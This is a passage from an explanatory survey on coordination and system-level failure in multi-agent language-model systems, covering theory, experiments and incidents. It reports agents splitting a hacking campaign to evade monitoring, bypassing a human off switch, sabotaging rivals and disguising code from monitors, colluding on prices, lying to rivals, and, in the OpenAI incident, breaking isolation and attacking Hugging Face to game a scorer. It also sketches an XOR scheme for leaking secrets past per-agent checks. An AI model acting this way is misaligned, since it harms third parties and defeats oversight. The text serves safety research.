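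Shared files are part of the state, but an agent's history contains only the parts of them it has opened. If a teammate then edits one of those files, the state changes and the agent's information about it is out of date.

The context window also has a maximum length. Once old text drops out, the agent acts on limited memory, like a finite-state controller, but with far more memory states than the controllers that planners compute.

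### No model to plan with

Nobody can write down the probability of every state change in a software project. Even with those probabilities, an exact planner would have too many actions to consider. If the vocabulary has 150,000 tokens and a reply can contain 160 of them, an agent has more than 10⁸⁰⁰ possible actions per turn.

Some results hold even when the probabilities are unknown. Extra information can't lower the best value a team could achieve, and no team can beat the best joint policy on average. But nobody can calculate that policy's value, so researchers often compare the team with a single agent that has all the information.

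This comparison is useful, but the single agent's score is not a true upper bound, because a partner might catch a mistake that a lone agent would miss. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a few cases where two agents with partial information did better than one agent with all of it.

### Whose reward?

A team may share a goal that nobody can express as a formula. *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning* (2026) handles this by having a person or an AI compare two complete runs and pick the better one. The agents still share one reward, even though it is hidden, so the idea of a best joint policy still makes sense.

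The theory no longer fits when the agents work for people with different interests. Pooling information can hurt one side of a negotiation, although it can't hurt a team with one reward and a good joint policy. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) recorded more than 2,500 runs with agents representing separate people or organisations, using recent models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In one scenario, a vendor's agent and a client's agent negotiated compensation for a service failure. They filed matching settlements of $24,000, which passed all ten checks of the outcome, but the vendor's agent scored 4 out of 10 for its conduct because it had disclosed confidential information about the failure's cause.

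Agents with different interests may also lie. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which an agent chose routes using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the agent could have identified the liar from contradictions between them. As this scout lied more often, Claude Mythos 5 stayed close to 85% accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

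### New members and slow replies

A joint policy has one rule per agent, so it doesn't cover an agent that joins halfway through. In theory, a designer who knows every agent that might join can fix this by including them all from the start and treating the absent ones as idle. The earlier results then still apply. When Shekkizhar and colleagues added specialists to a working team, the agents often stopped sending tasks to the right teammate.

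The standard model also has all agents act at the same time. Real agents finish their work at different times. A designer can represent this by dividing time into short steps, most of which agents spend working or waiting. The theory still applies, but the horizon becomes much longer. Plans that depend on counting steps, such as the three-step tiger plan, also need a shared clock.

Delays also make silence harder to interpret. In the tiger game, agent 1 could take silence to mean that agent 2 agreed, but a late reply at first looks the same as no reply. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that lead agents routinely submitted their final work before their teammates had answered, and did so more often in larger teams.

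### No joint plan

Developers usually write a prompt for each role and rely on the models' general training to coordinate the agents. They do not compute the agents' policies jointly, as a Dec-POMDP planner would. Using copies of one model does not solve the coordination problem, since copies often failed in the zero-shot tests.

The best joint policy still sets an upper limit on how well the team can do. Unlike the two agents in the tiger game, though, language-model agents can't use an agreed plan to interpret each other's actions. They have to make their plan while they work, usually by talking.

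### Facts that only one agent knows

If agents can exchange messages freely and reliably, a good joint policy can pool all their information. Anthropic tested whether language models do this by having groups of four discuss a choice between two options, such as job candidates or properties, and then vote.

For example, suppose all four agents know three points in favour of candidate A and one in favour of candidate B. Each also knows one more point in favour of B that nobody else knows. Every agent sees A ahead three to two, but together they know five points in favour of B. Stasser and Titus introduced this kind of task, called a hidden profile, in 1985 to study human groups.

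In groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents, a majority chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups of the other Claude models did so 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was right in nearly every case. Each figure comes from 400 discussions. If four agents voted at random, the better option would get at least three votes 31% of the time, so most of these models' discussions helped little or made things worse.

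The agents could have listed every fact they had, so the limit was how they used the channel. Anthropic compares the result to human groups, whose members often don't mention a fact that only they know, or don't press it once the others agree with each other.

Another possible reason is that agents don't realise their information is unique. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) uses hidden-profile tasks in which agents aren't told whether the others have different facts. In a Dec-POMDP with a joint plan, the agents would know who might have observed what.

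Shekkizhar and colleagues saw a similar problem in legal work. Lead agents had a directory of their teammates, but mostly contacted them only when the task stated who held the missing documents. One lead agent reported that an expert's report was "not provided", although a teammate it had never contacted had the report.

It is unclear how reliably better models solve this. Anthropic found that performance rose with model intelligence, but most of the improvement came from one model. *Consilience* (2026) describes an earlier test of 15 models on 65 hidden-profile tasks, in which neither model size nor general reasoning ability reliably predicted success.

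### The collaboration tax

Sun and colleagues measured the loss from splitting information on 32 puzzles that a single agent can usually solve. They define the collaboration tax as

tax = score of one agent with the whole puzzle − score of two copies with part of it each.

Across 11 models, teams scored lower than single agents, but the gap shrank steadily as capability rose. The weakest models lost about half their single-agent score. Every model lost most on spatial puzzles, where the agents have to agree on a coordinate system, and least on puzzles with a list of constraints to satisfy.

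Sun and colleagues describe the tax as the loss from decentralisation in Marschak's team theory. But Arrow's managers lose output because they can't learn each other's stocks, while these agents could exchange up to 50 rounds of messages. That should be enough to share the whole puzzle, so the best joint policy would have little or no tax. The tax therefore mainly measures how badly the models use their message channel.

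In failed runs, agents often made up facts, didn't ask for what they were missing, answered without combining both views, or accepted an answer without recalculating it. Adding a prompt instruction against each of these errors reduced the tax by about 38% (95% confidence interval 24% to 52%).

Pairing a weak model with a strong one raises the score, but not to the level of two strong models. Two copies of GPT-5 scored 0.93, two copies of GPT-4.1 nano scored 0.35, and mixed pairs scored 0.71 or 0.76, depending on which model went first.

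### When talking makes the team worse

In *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (Dongre and Hakkani-Tür, 2026), two agents did simulated housework, such as finding, moving and cleaning objects. One controlled a four-legged robot and the other a humanoid, and they started in different rooms. The table shows the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A conflict means both agents chose the same action on the same object at the same time.

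| Messages | Tasks completed | Conflict rate | Messages per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 71% | 94% | 0 |
| each uses up an action | 53% | 1.5% | 3.8 |
| free | 41% | 22% | 13.4 |

When the agents could talk to each other, they duplicated almost no work but completed fewer tasks. Two other models showed the same pattern. Free messages can't lower the best achievable success rate, so the agents must have used them badly.

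About two-thirds of the objects that agents mentioned were ones neither agent had seen. Some of these may have been guesses about what they would find, but others were made up, and the partner might base its plans on them. When the researchers counted only objects that at least one agent had seen, they found that messages made the agents' beliefs about the house more alike. But agents that never talked ended up with the most similar beliefs, because both explored most of the house.

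These models are old, and the limit of 10,000 simulator steps left the silent agents enough time to duplicate work. The reduction in conflicts might matter more under a tighter limit.

### Better messages, fewer correct blocks

In *CRAFT* (Nath, VanderHoeven and Krishnaswamy, 2026), three "directors" each see only one wall of a target structure made of coloured blocks. They send instructions to a "builder", which sees only the unfinished structure and makes one move per turn for 20 turns.

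Nath and colleagues tested 15 models as directors and scored them on progress, the average of three measures of how closely the result matches the target, where 1 is a perfect match. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest at 0.675, but Mistral-7B, a small older model, was close behind at 0.631. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only 0.285. The seven proprietary models averaged 0.387, compared with 0.525 for the eight open-weight models.

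A language-model grader nevertheless scored the proprietary models higher on their private reasoning and their messages. Their directors often pointed out errors that only they could see, which led to repeated requests to remove blocks. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, about 40% of turns were removals, but the state of the board justified a removal in only about 13%. Each unnecessary removal uses a turn and may undo useful work.

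Individual directors' grades were about the same whether or not the builder then made a recommended move, but their messages together differed in whether they gave the builder enough information to find a good move. Testing each director's messages separately could therefore miss the problem.

The ranking may not hold for other teams. The builder was always GPT-4o mini, an older small model that saw only the current turn's messages and chose from up to five valid moves. Directors that send too many corrections for this builder might do well with a more capable builder, just as the best action in the tiger game depends on the partner.

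### Dividing up a software project

Agents can also avoid coordination problems by dividing the work. Anthropic gave teams of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and they shared a discussion forum and a code repository.

An agent changes the shared code by submitting a pull request, which someone then has to merge. A team of 80 agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests, and a team of 80 running Opus 4.6 opened 980, but both teams merged only a small share of them. Many of the pull requests conflicted with each other, and the agents abandoned them.

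Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their pull requests, but the typical agent wrote nearly all the code in the files it worked on. Only Sonnet 5 agents had a high merge rate and also shared files substantially. Assigning specific roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

Separate files remove many, but not all, of the links in the coordination graph. For example, combat code has to work with the code that tracks a player's weapons, even if different agents own the two files. The experiment doesn't show whether sharing files leads to better software, because all the games were poor. They ran too fast for people to play and had confusing interfaces.

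### Searching for bugs

Searching for security bugs requires less coordination, since an agent that misses one doesn't stop its teammates from finding others. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 open-source projects while sharing a forum and reviewing each other's findings. It compared them with independent agents, each assigned to a part of the code.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinated team found 266 bugs and the independent agents found 21. But the team processed about four times as many tokens, and about half the bugs it found were outside the core directories where the independent agents were told to look. Within those directories, Anthropic judged that the two methods found a comparable number of bugs per token.

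Only 12 bugs appeared on both lists, and Anthropic calls the methods largely complementary. But the independent agents found just nine bugs that the team missed, which would add about 3% to the team's total. The team found 254 that the independent agents missed, many of them in places those agents weren't told to search.

### Training agents as a team

Reinforcement learning can partly make up for the missing joint plan. *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* trains pairs of small language models with a central critic. Each agent also has a small network that summarises the agent's information and is trained to predict hidden facts about the task and the partner's type of action. In the table, "beliefs" refers to this addition.

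| Task | Untrained pair | One trained agent | Trained pair | Trained pair with beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gathering resources in Minecraft | 0 | 70.1 | 78.4 | **92.8** |
| building a bridge in Minecraft | 0 | 30.1 | 80.6 | **94.4** |
| answering from English and Chinese sources | 45.0 | 51.9 | 45.1 | **53.2** |
| answering from text and tables | 11.3 | 19.7 | 47.6 | **58.5** |
| operating a simulated phone | 33.3 | 55.8 | 59.2 | **77.5** |
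| organising files | 53.8 | 66.9 | 58.9 | **73.0** |

Training helped a great deal on the Minecraft tasks, where untrained pairs never succeeded. But dividing the work did not always help. In the file-organising tasks, one agent could only read and the other could only make changes, and an ordinary trained pair did worse than a single agent that could do both.

The belief network accounts for much of the improvement, but the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of a better summary, because the network also receives organised information about the task and learns from hidden facts that the ordinary pairs never get as training targets. The researchers also designed detailed rewards for intermediate steps in each task, and the test sets contain 3 to 30 cases. The results show only that a pair can learn to coordinate on a narrow task.

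### What failure records leave out

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied how these teams fail across many tasks. Experts analysed about 150 records of runs to develop MAST, a list of 14 types of failure in three groups. The researchers then applied MAST to more than 1,600 records from seven popular multi-agent frameworks. About 44% of the failures involved the design of the system, such as agents repeating steps or not knowing when to stop. Another 32% were breakdowns between agents, and 24% involved checking the work.

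The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama, all released by early 2025, so these percentages may not apply to current systems. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) used the same categories with newer models. With Gemini 3 Flash, incorrect checking occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. Incorrect checking is therefore a good marker of failure, but not necessarily the original cause, since a wrong final answer often means that a check missed an earlier error.

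Withheld information accounts for less than 1% of the failures in MAST. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorts 3,211 failed runs into 26 detailed types, and poor information sharing is also among the rarest there. But poor information sharing was the main obstacle in the hidden-profile tests.

Part of the difference probably comes from the tasks, because agents in many frameworks start with much the same information. Withheld facts are also hard to spot in a conversation, because they don't appear in the messages being labeled. Shekkizhar and colleagues needed records of which documents each agent held to tell that the expert's report in the legal case was available.

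## How can a system fail when every agent passes its own tests?

A system-level failure is a failure of the combined system that testing each agent alone does not reveal. For example, the Cat and Dog agents had opposite light signals, and self-play could not reveal that they would fail together.

A test of one agent usually holds its surroundings fixed, including what other agents can do, what instructions they have and how busy the shared machines are. In a deployed system, all of these can change. The table lists some failures that can result, including some where the agents share a goal and others where their goals conflict.

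| Case | Cause of the failure | Evidence | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| a hacking campaign split into harmless-looking tasks | combination | real event | shared |
| two advertising agents that bypass an off switch | combination | mathematical model | shared |
| two agents that rely on the same flawed identity check | correlation | laboratory | shared |
| agents that flood a job queue | competition for a resource | laboratory | separate |
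| agents that rewrite one program in different languages | conflicting instructions | laboratory | conflicting |
| rival sellers that match prices | collusion | laboratory | separate |
| supposedly isolated agents that attack a company | an unexpected link | real event | separate at first, then partly shared |

### Harmless parts that combine

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that two safe agents can make an unsafe team. The smallest example needs three abilities and one rule. Suppose one agent can read customer records, another can send email outside the company, and anyone with both abilities can leak the records. The abilities that each agent or team can reach are then

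- first agent alone: {read}
- second agent alone: {send}
- both together: {read, send, leak}.

A team can fail a test for leaks that each of its agents passes, but only if some rule has at least two conditions. If every rule had just one condition, any ability the team could reach would follow from something a single agent already had, so that agent could reach it alone.

Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied this effect for decades. Franco and Gershenson (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*. They use a different model, in which an agent is unsafe if it ever asks to run a program that behaves like a dangerous one.

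These proofs show that such failures are possible, but they don't show how often they happen. One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that safe parts always make a safe whole. Spera also examined 900 records of AI systems using several tools and found that 42.6% contained a step with more than one prerequisite. But most such steps may be harmless, as in Spera's example of an agent that can book a flight only once it has both a price and a visa check. The proofs also don't rule out safe combinations, which engineers can sometimes guarantee with contracts between components.

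Attackers have deliberately combined harmless-looking tasks to do harm. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A hacking group had Claude break the campaign into tasks that looked harmless, then gave them to separate Claude agents. This got past Anthropic's monitoring.

An instruction that works well for one agent can also cause a problem when two agents follow it together. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make six agents misbehave. The agents had email accounts, chat channels and control of their own virtual machines. One researcher told two of them to answer each other's messages and add a follow-up question. If an agent with this instruction were talking to a person, it would stop when the person stopped replying. Neither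 agent's instructions gave it a reason to stop, and the exchange continued for at least nine days, though it used only about 60,000 tokens.

### Agents that would each accept an off switch

An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows that a group of agents may not be corrigible even if each agent is corrigible on its own.

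In the main example, two agents each control an advertising campaign. Each can launch its campaign without permission, wait for a manager to decide, or scrap it. The agents share the firm's profit, so they have the same goal. But each expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 on average and the other's to lose 0.48. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget between them, and the profit is 0.4 times what the first would earn alone plus 0.6 times what the second would earn alone.

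The manager knows the true profits but makes random mistakes. For example, if a campaign is worth 1 and the only alternative is to scrap it, the manager approves it 73% of the time. Each cell gives the profit that agent 1 expects, then the profit that agent 2 expects.

| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | **−0.10, 0.10** | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
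| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 scraps | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If the other agent scraps its campaign, each agent prefers to wait, by 0.49 to 0.48, so both pass an individual test. But if agent 2 waits, agent 1 prefers to launch, by 0.41 to 0.39. Agent 2 then prefers to launch too, by 0.10 to 0.03. The only pure Nash equilibrium is for both to launch, bypassing the manager, although each expects a higher profit if both wait. An agent that waits lets the manager run only the other campaign, which it expects to lose money.

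The margins are small because the example is close to a threshold. With this much uncertainty and this manager, even an agent acting alone would stop waiting if it expected its campaign to earn more than 0.5. If the manager never made mistakes, waiting would never be worse than launching.

Individual tests are enough if the two campaigns' profits add up, because whatever one agent does then changes the value of all the other's options by the same amount and cannot change which is best. But even a small interaction between the campaigns can change which option is best. Suppose an agent expects 0.4 from its campaign, and running both campaigns earns a bonus of 0.15. The agent would wait if it were alone, but if its partner launches, its own campaign is worth 0.55, so it launches too.

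Agrawal and colleagues found similar failures with several other ways of combining profits. Their model has only two agents, which choose at the same time and cannot talk, so it does not show how often real agents would behave this way.

In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues imagine a case with conflicting goals, in which two countries' AI systems detect the same cyber threat. Each system gets a payoff of 6 if both wait for human approval and 3 if both act. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Both waiting is an equilibrium, but so is both acting, because a system that expects the other to act does better by acting too.

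### The same mistake at the same time

Suppose five agents check a piece of work, and each makes an error 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, all five fail together with probability 0.05⁵, or about 3 times in 10 million. If every error has a cause that affects all five, they fail together 5% of the time. The middle row of the table covers a case where a shared cause makes all five fail 1% of the time and their other errors are independent.

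| Errors | One agent fails | At least three fail | All five fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| independent | 5% | 0.12% | 0.00003% |
| one-fifth shared | 5% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| all shared | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Testing the agents separately would show a 5% error rate in every row. But in the middle row, where a shared cause produces only a fifth of each agent's errors, all five fail together about 32,000 times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

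Agents built on the same model often make the same choices. In an early version of Anthropic's game-building experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time named their branch of the code "mvp-game-loop". When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each build something impressive, more than half built one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures even though they could have warned each other. In a repeated game where agents could cooperate or betray each other, they all chose the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same moment, which lowered their rewards.

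These agents had nearly identical instructions and surroundings. Anthropic expects more variety in deployed agents, but still less than among people facing the same situation. The examples also mostly concern similar choices, so a designer can't get an error correlation from them to put into the table.

Shapira and colleagues found two agents relying on the same flawed identity check. A researcher emailed both agents, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts, including the one on the chat service Discord. Both agents correctly rejected the email. But they confirmed their owner's identity by asking the Discord account, and an impostor who controlled that account could have answered too. They then told each other they had handled it well, and one called the agreement "good redundancy". Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and trusted the same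 account, so the second check added little protection against this mistake.

Errors can also become correlated after deployment. Anderson distinguishes between bad behavior that spreads from one agent to another and bad behavior that something in a shared environment, such as a company's code repository, triggers in many agents at once. The second kind doesn't require the agents to communicate.

### A flooded queue

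Anthropic had agents manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth. The agents had no other way to coordinate, so they set up background programs that tried to submit their jobs 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,000 requests.

On an idle system, an agent might get its job accepted quickly this way, so it could pass a test when run alone. Problems arise when many agents do the same thing. Similar agents are more likely to do this, but competition for a scarce resource can cause congestion even among agents that use different tactics. The figures come from a single run and do not show how many jobs the system would have accepted if the agents had taken turns.

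### One program, three languages

In another Anthropic experiment, three copies of the same model were told to convert a Python program on a shared machine, each to a different language, within four hours. None knew about the others at first. Anthropic designed the test after seeing similar behavior in real use.

Every model tested soon assumed that the other agents were deliberately obstructing it. The agents locked each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down competing programs, and disguised their own code as another agent's. One copy of Opus 4.6 planned to pass its program off as a rival's so that the rival's monitoring would leave it alone.

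Anthropic ran 120 trials per model and sorted them into four outcomes: force, where an agent locked the others out; passivity, where all but one agent gave up; truce, where all agreed to a settlement; and no settlement.

| Model | How the trials ended |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 98% in a truce |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | mostly settled within two hours |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | mostly by force or with no settlement |

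Despite Mythos 5's result, its agents still sometimes fought. In some trials with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, one agent locked the others out, then reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily more cooperative and can take forceful action faster.

No joint policy could have satisfied all three instructions, so better coordination could limit the damage but not complete every task. In many trials that ended in a truce, the agents cleaned up their sabotage and asked a person to decide. In several Mythos 5 trials, they instead held a contest to see which version ran best. The agent using the Rust language looked for measures that would seem neutral but favor Rust. When it won, the others abandoned their instructions, although the people who gave those instructions had not agreed to a contest.

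### Matching prices without an agreement

Agents can also coordinate too well. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods they could all buy for 10, with each trying to maximize its own profit. In a standard game of this kind, customers buy from the cheapest seller, and sellers tied for the lowest price split the sales.

Suppose three sellers charge 14 and share 90 customers, so each earns 120. A seller that cuts its price to 13.99 would win every customer and earn about 359, but only until the others match the new price. If the sellers keep undercutting each other, the price falls towards 10 and each earns almost nothing, instead of the 120 it would earn if they all kept charging 14.

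When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Without the channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list. As in Witsenhausen's problem, agents can convey information through their actions when they have no channel for sending it.

The evidence of collusion is stronger for the agents that could talk. Sellers with equal costs can also end up with equal prices under full competition, so matching prices alone do not prove collusion. The important measure is how far prices stay above 10.

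A test of one seller's profit would count high prices as a success, because the score leaves out the customers who pay them. Training each agent to resist hostile agents can make the problem worse. Anderson reports that in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated contest between businesses, Claude lied to rivals, threatened them and formed illegal cartels. Anthropic attributed this partly to such training. The behavior disappeared when Anthropic left that training and some business-specific training out of Opus 4.8.

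### What agents pass on to each other

Even intended connections can carry more than designers expect. In the study by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to save a link to a set of rules that the researcher could edit. The researcher later added "holidays" with special instructions, and Ash followed them by trying to get other agents to shut down. Ash also shared the link with another agent without being told to, which gave the researcher a possible way to influence that agent too.

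In a shared channel, an agent called Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code to compare with its supposed twin. Flux resolved the confusion after about six minutes. A test without the shared channel would not have shown this mistake.

Communication also helped these agents. After a researcher asked two of them to move files, one refused and warned the other that the request looked like manipulation. The second had already complied, but it agreed to be more careful. These are individual cases, many of them from deliberate attacks, so they show what can happen but not how often.

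### Agents that nobody meant to connect

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in cybersecurity tests. It intended each agent to work in isolation, but many found a way to communicate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and 13. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

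Many of the agents had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to trick the program that scored them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most already had the answers they needed but thought the scorer would also check how they had found them. The scorer didn't check this, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

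The agents divided up the work and sometimes took on each other's goals. Some ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. Wijk and colleagues concluded that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved some of the group's results, however long it ran. One agent paused because it recognised that the next step would be unauthorised, but another set a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead. Agents also sometimes interfered with each other's work.

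OpenAI designed its testing as if one agent's actions could not affect what another observed. A factored model of that assumption would have no links between the agents. But the agents shared infrastructure, which linked them, much as a shared junction can link traffic lights that a planner treats as unrelated.

But the incident is not a clear case of every agent passing its own tests. OpenAI was running the agents with reduced safeguards, and it later found from the training records that cheating and unauthorised communication had increased during training. Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Tests of single agents could have revealed that tendency, but not how much the agents could achieve by pooling their work or how readily they would follow each other. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the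 board during the main attack joined in.

People at OpenAI saw warning signs, but the information did not reach everyone who needed it. In late May, one team noticed an agent using an improvised message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that staff traced a security alert to such a board on June 27 but decided not to stop the evaluation. The leaders who handled a related security problem on July 5 did not know about the board or understand its importance. Their repairs erased it by chance, but the agents had built another by July 8.

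Some details of the agents' behavior remain uncertain. The outside investigators had six days and relied heavily on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the attack, to read the records. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Cotra says the investigators do not believe that agent deceived them but cannot confirm this.

Besides the unexpected connections made by OpenAI's models, Anderson describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which copies of Claude Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across separate runs. Evaluators who treat such runs as independent may credit one agent with the combined work of several.

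## Can failures of the whole system be detected or ruled out?

Suppose three agents each write one bit, 0 or 1, to their own log in every round. The first two choose their bits at random. The third writes 1 if those two bits differ and 0 if they match, an operation called exclusive-or (XOR).

Each log on its own looks like a series of coin flips. So does any pair of logs, because all four combinations of two bits are equally likely. But only four of the eight combinations of three bits ever occur, so comparing all three logs round by round reveals the pattern. Three independent agents would have about a one-in-a-million chance of following it for 20 consecutive rounds. If one agent's log is off by a single round, though, all eight combinations become equally likely.

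Two agents could leak a password if one publishes a random string of bits and the other publishes the XOR of that string and the password. Neither string alone reveals anything, but anyone who has both can recover the password. With ten agents, the last could publish the XOR of the password and the other nine strings, and then even nine of the ten strings would reveal nothing. This is an extreme case. A flooded job queue, by contrast, would show up in almost any agent's log.

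### Measuring what agents do together

Mutual information, written I(X; Y), measures, in bits, how much information X gives about Y. In the XOR example, neither the first agent's bit nor the second's gives any information about the third's, but together they determine it. Information that several sources provide only jointly is called synergy.

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) looks for synergy in a guessing game. Ten agents each name a number, and the total has to match a hidden target. They cannot communicate, do not know the group's size, and learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten respond to "too low" by adding 5, the total jumps by 50 and may overshoot, so they do better if they respond differently from one another.

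One of Riedl's tests calculates

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁),

where Vₜ is the group's error in round t and Xₖ,ₜ is agent k's guess. A positive score means that the group's error predicts its own next value better than the separate guesses do when their contributions are added up. But the score can miss synergy in groups whose members behave alike. If all ten guesses carry the same one bit about the next error, and the group's error carries that bit too, the score is 1 − 10 = −9, which would hide any synergy elsewhere in the group.

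Riedl also tested pairs and triples of agents and compared their scores with those from shuffled data. Across 600 groups of GPT-4.1 agents, the combined evidence for synergy was very strong. But only about 3.5% of the groups individually passed the usual 5% significance threshold, no more than would be expected by chance. The test can detect a small shift across hundreds of groups, but an operator can't use it to determine whether a particular group is coordinating.

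Synergy isn't a sign of failure either. Neither synergy nor redundancy (several agents carrying the same information) predicted success on its own, but groups with both did better. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) recommends using such measures to test whether a team is more than the sum of its parts. An operator has to define a failure before detecting it. If failure means that the agents' total spending exceeds a budget, for instance, the operator can detect it by adding up their records, without searching for hidden patterns.

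Searching for unknown patterns also takes a lot of data. Riedl sorts each guess into one of two categories, so ten agents can produce 1,024 combinations in each round. A game of a few dozen rounds would leave most of them unseen. Riedl acknowledges that tests limited to pairs will miss synergy among larger groups.

### Checking fixed policies

If we know the model and the agents' policies, we can calculate how often the system will fail. Suppose the environment has 10 states and each agent follows a finite-state controller with five memory states. With n agents, the combined system has 10 × 5ⁿ states, one for each combination of the environment's state and the agents' memory states. That is 250 for two agents and about 98 million for ten.

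Let pₖ(x) be the probability that the system fails within k steps of combined state x. It is 1 if x is already a failure. Otherwise it is 0 for k = 0, and for later steps

pₖ(x) = Σ P(x′ | x) · pₖ₋₁(x′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states x′. For two agents, each step of this calculation updates 250 numbers.

Finding good controllers is much harder than checking them. With three actions and two observations, an agent has (3 × 5²)⁵, or about 2.4 billion, possible five-state controllers, and two agents have about 5.6 × 10¹⁸ possible pairs of controllers. Checking also becomes impractical as the team grows, because twenty agents would make a system with about 10¹⁵ states.

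A calculation like this can reveal failures that neither controller has by itself. Two synchronised agents with the six-node tiger controller earn 5.19 every three steps. If one agent starts a step later than the other and nothing else changes, an agent that opens a door restarts the game just as its partner listens for the second time. The combined system still has only 72 states, and working through them shows that the team loses about 16.2 every three steps on average, compared with a loss of 6 if both agents always listened.

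### When do local checks add up?

Engineers can often avoid analysing the combined system by giving each agent an assume-guarantee contract. The contract lists what the agent may assume about its surroundings and what it guarantees as long as those assumptions hold. In the simplest case, agent 1 always guarantees G and agent 2 guarantees P whenever G holds, so together they guarantee P.

Suppose ten agents share a job queue that can handle 30 requests a second, and each guarantees to send at most three a second. Checking each agent separately is enough to show that they won't overload the queue, because the total load is the sum of what the agents send and they affect the queue in no other way. If an eleventh agent joins with the same guarantee, every agent still passes its own check, but the load can reach 33 requests a second.

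Contracts can also depend on each other. Suppose two agents edit the same file, and each promises not to overwrite the other's work as long as the other keeps the same promise. If both overwrite at once, neither has broken its contract. To prevent this, each agent can instead promise not to overwrite at the first step, and not to overwrite at any later step if the other has kept its promise at every earlier step. If both keep these contracts, neither ever overwrites the other's work, because there can be no first violation, by one agent or by both at once.

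The same fix does not work for promises that something will eventually happen. If each of two agents promises to cross a bridge once the other has crossed, both can wait forever without breaking their contracts.

A contract also has to forbid the behavior that causes the failure. If it only required each agent's output to look random, the agents could still leak the password as described above. Forbidding agents from using the password in anything they publish would prevent the leak.

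For language-model agents, the main difficulty is showing that an agent will keep its contract in every situation. Nobody can yet prove this by inspecting a large model, so operators have to test the agent or enforce the contract with surrounding software.

### What no algorithm can decide

Unlike checking, which starts with given policies, distributed synthesis is the problem of deciding whether any policies can meet a specification whatever the environment does. Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved in 1990 that this problem is undecidable, even for two agents that receive separate inputs and cannot communicate. As in the tiling proof, a specification can force such agents to answer from a single shared pattern. Without a time limit, that pattern can describe the run of any computer program, so an algorithm for synthesis could also determine whether an arbitrary program ever stops, which no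 algorithm can do.

The problem becomes decidable if information flows only one way along a chain of agents, although the computation required can still grow extremely fast. It is also decidable if the designer fixes the number of memory states, because that leaves finitely many controllers to check.

In 2004, Stavros Tripakis studied a problem closer to monitoring, in which each agent keeps a perfect log of its own events and an investigator later collects all the logs. The logs don't always show whether the system failed, because a failure can depend on the order of events in different logs. For example, if agent 1 writes a file and agent 2 reads it, the logs contain one write and one read whichever came first, but reading first may be a failure. Tripakis called a property jointly observable if the collected logs are always enough to determine whether it holds. He proved that no algorithm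 can determine, for every finite-state system with two or more observers, whether a given property is jointly observable.

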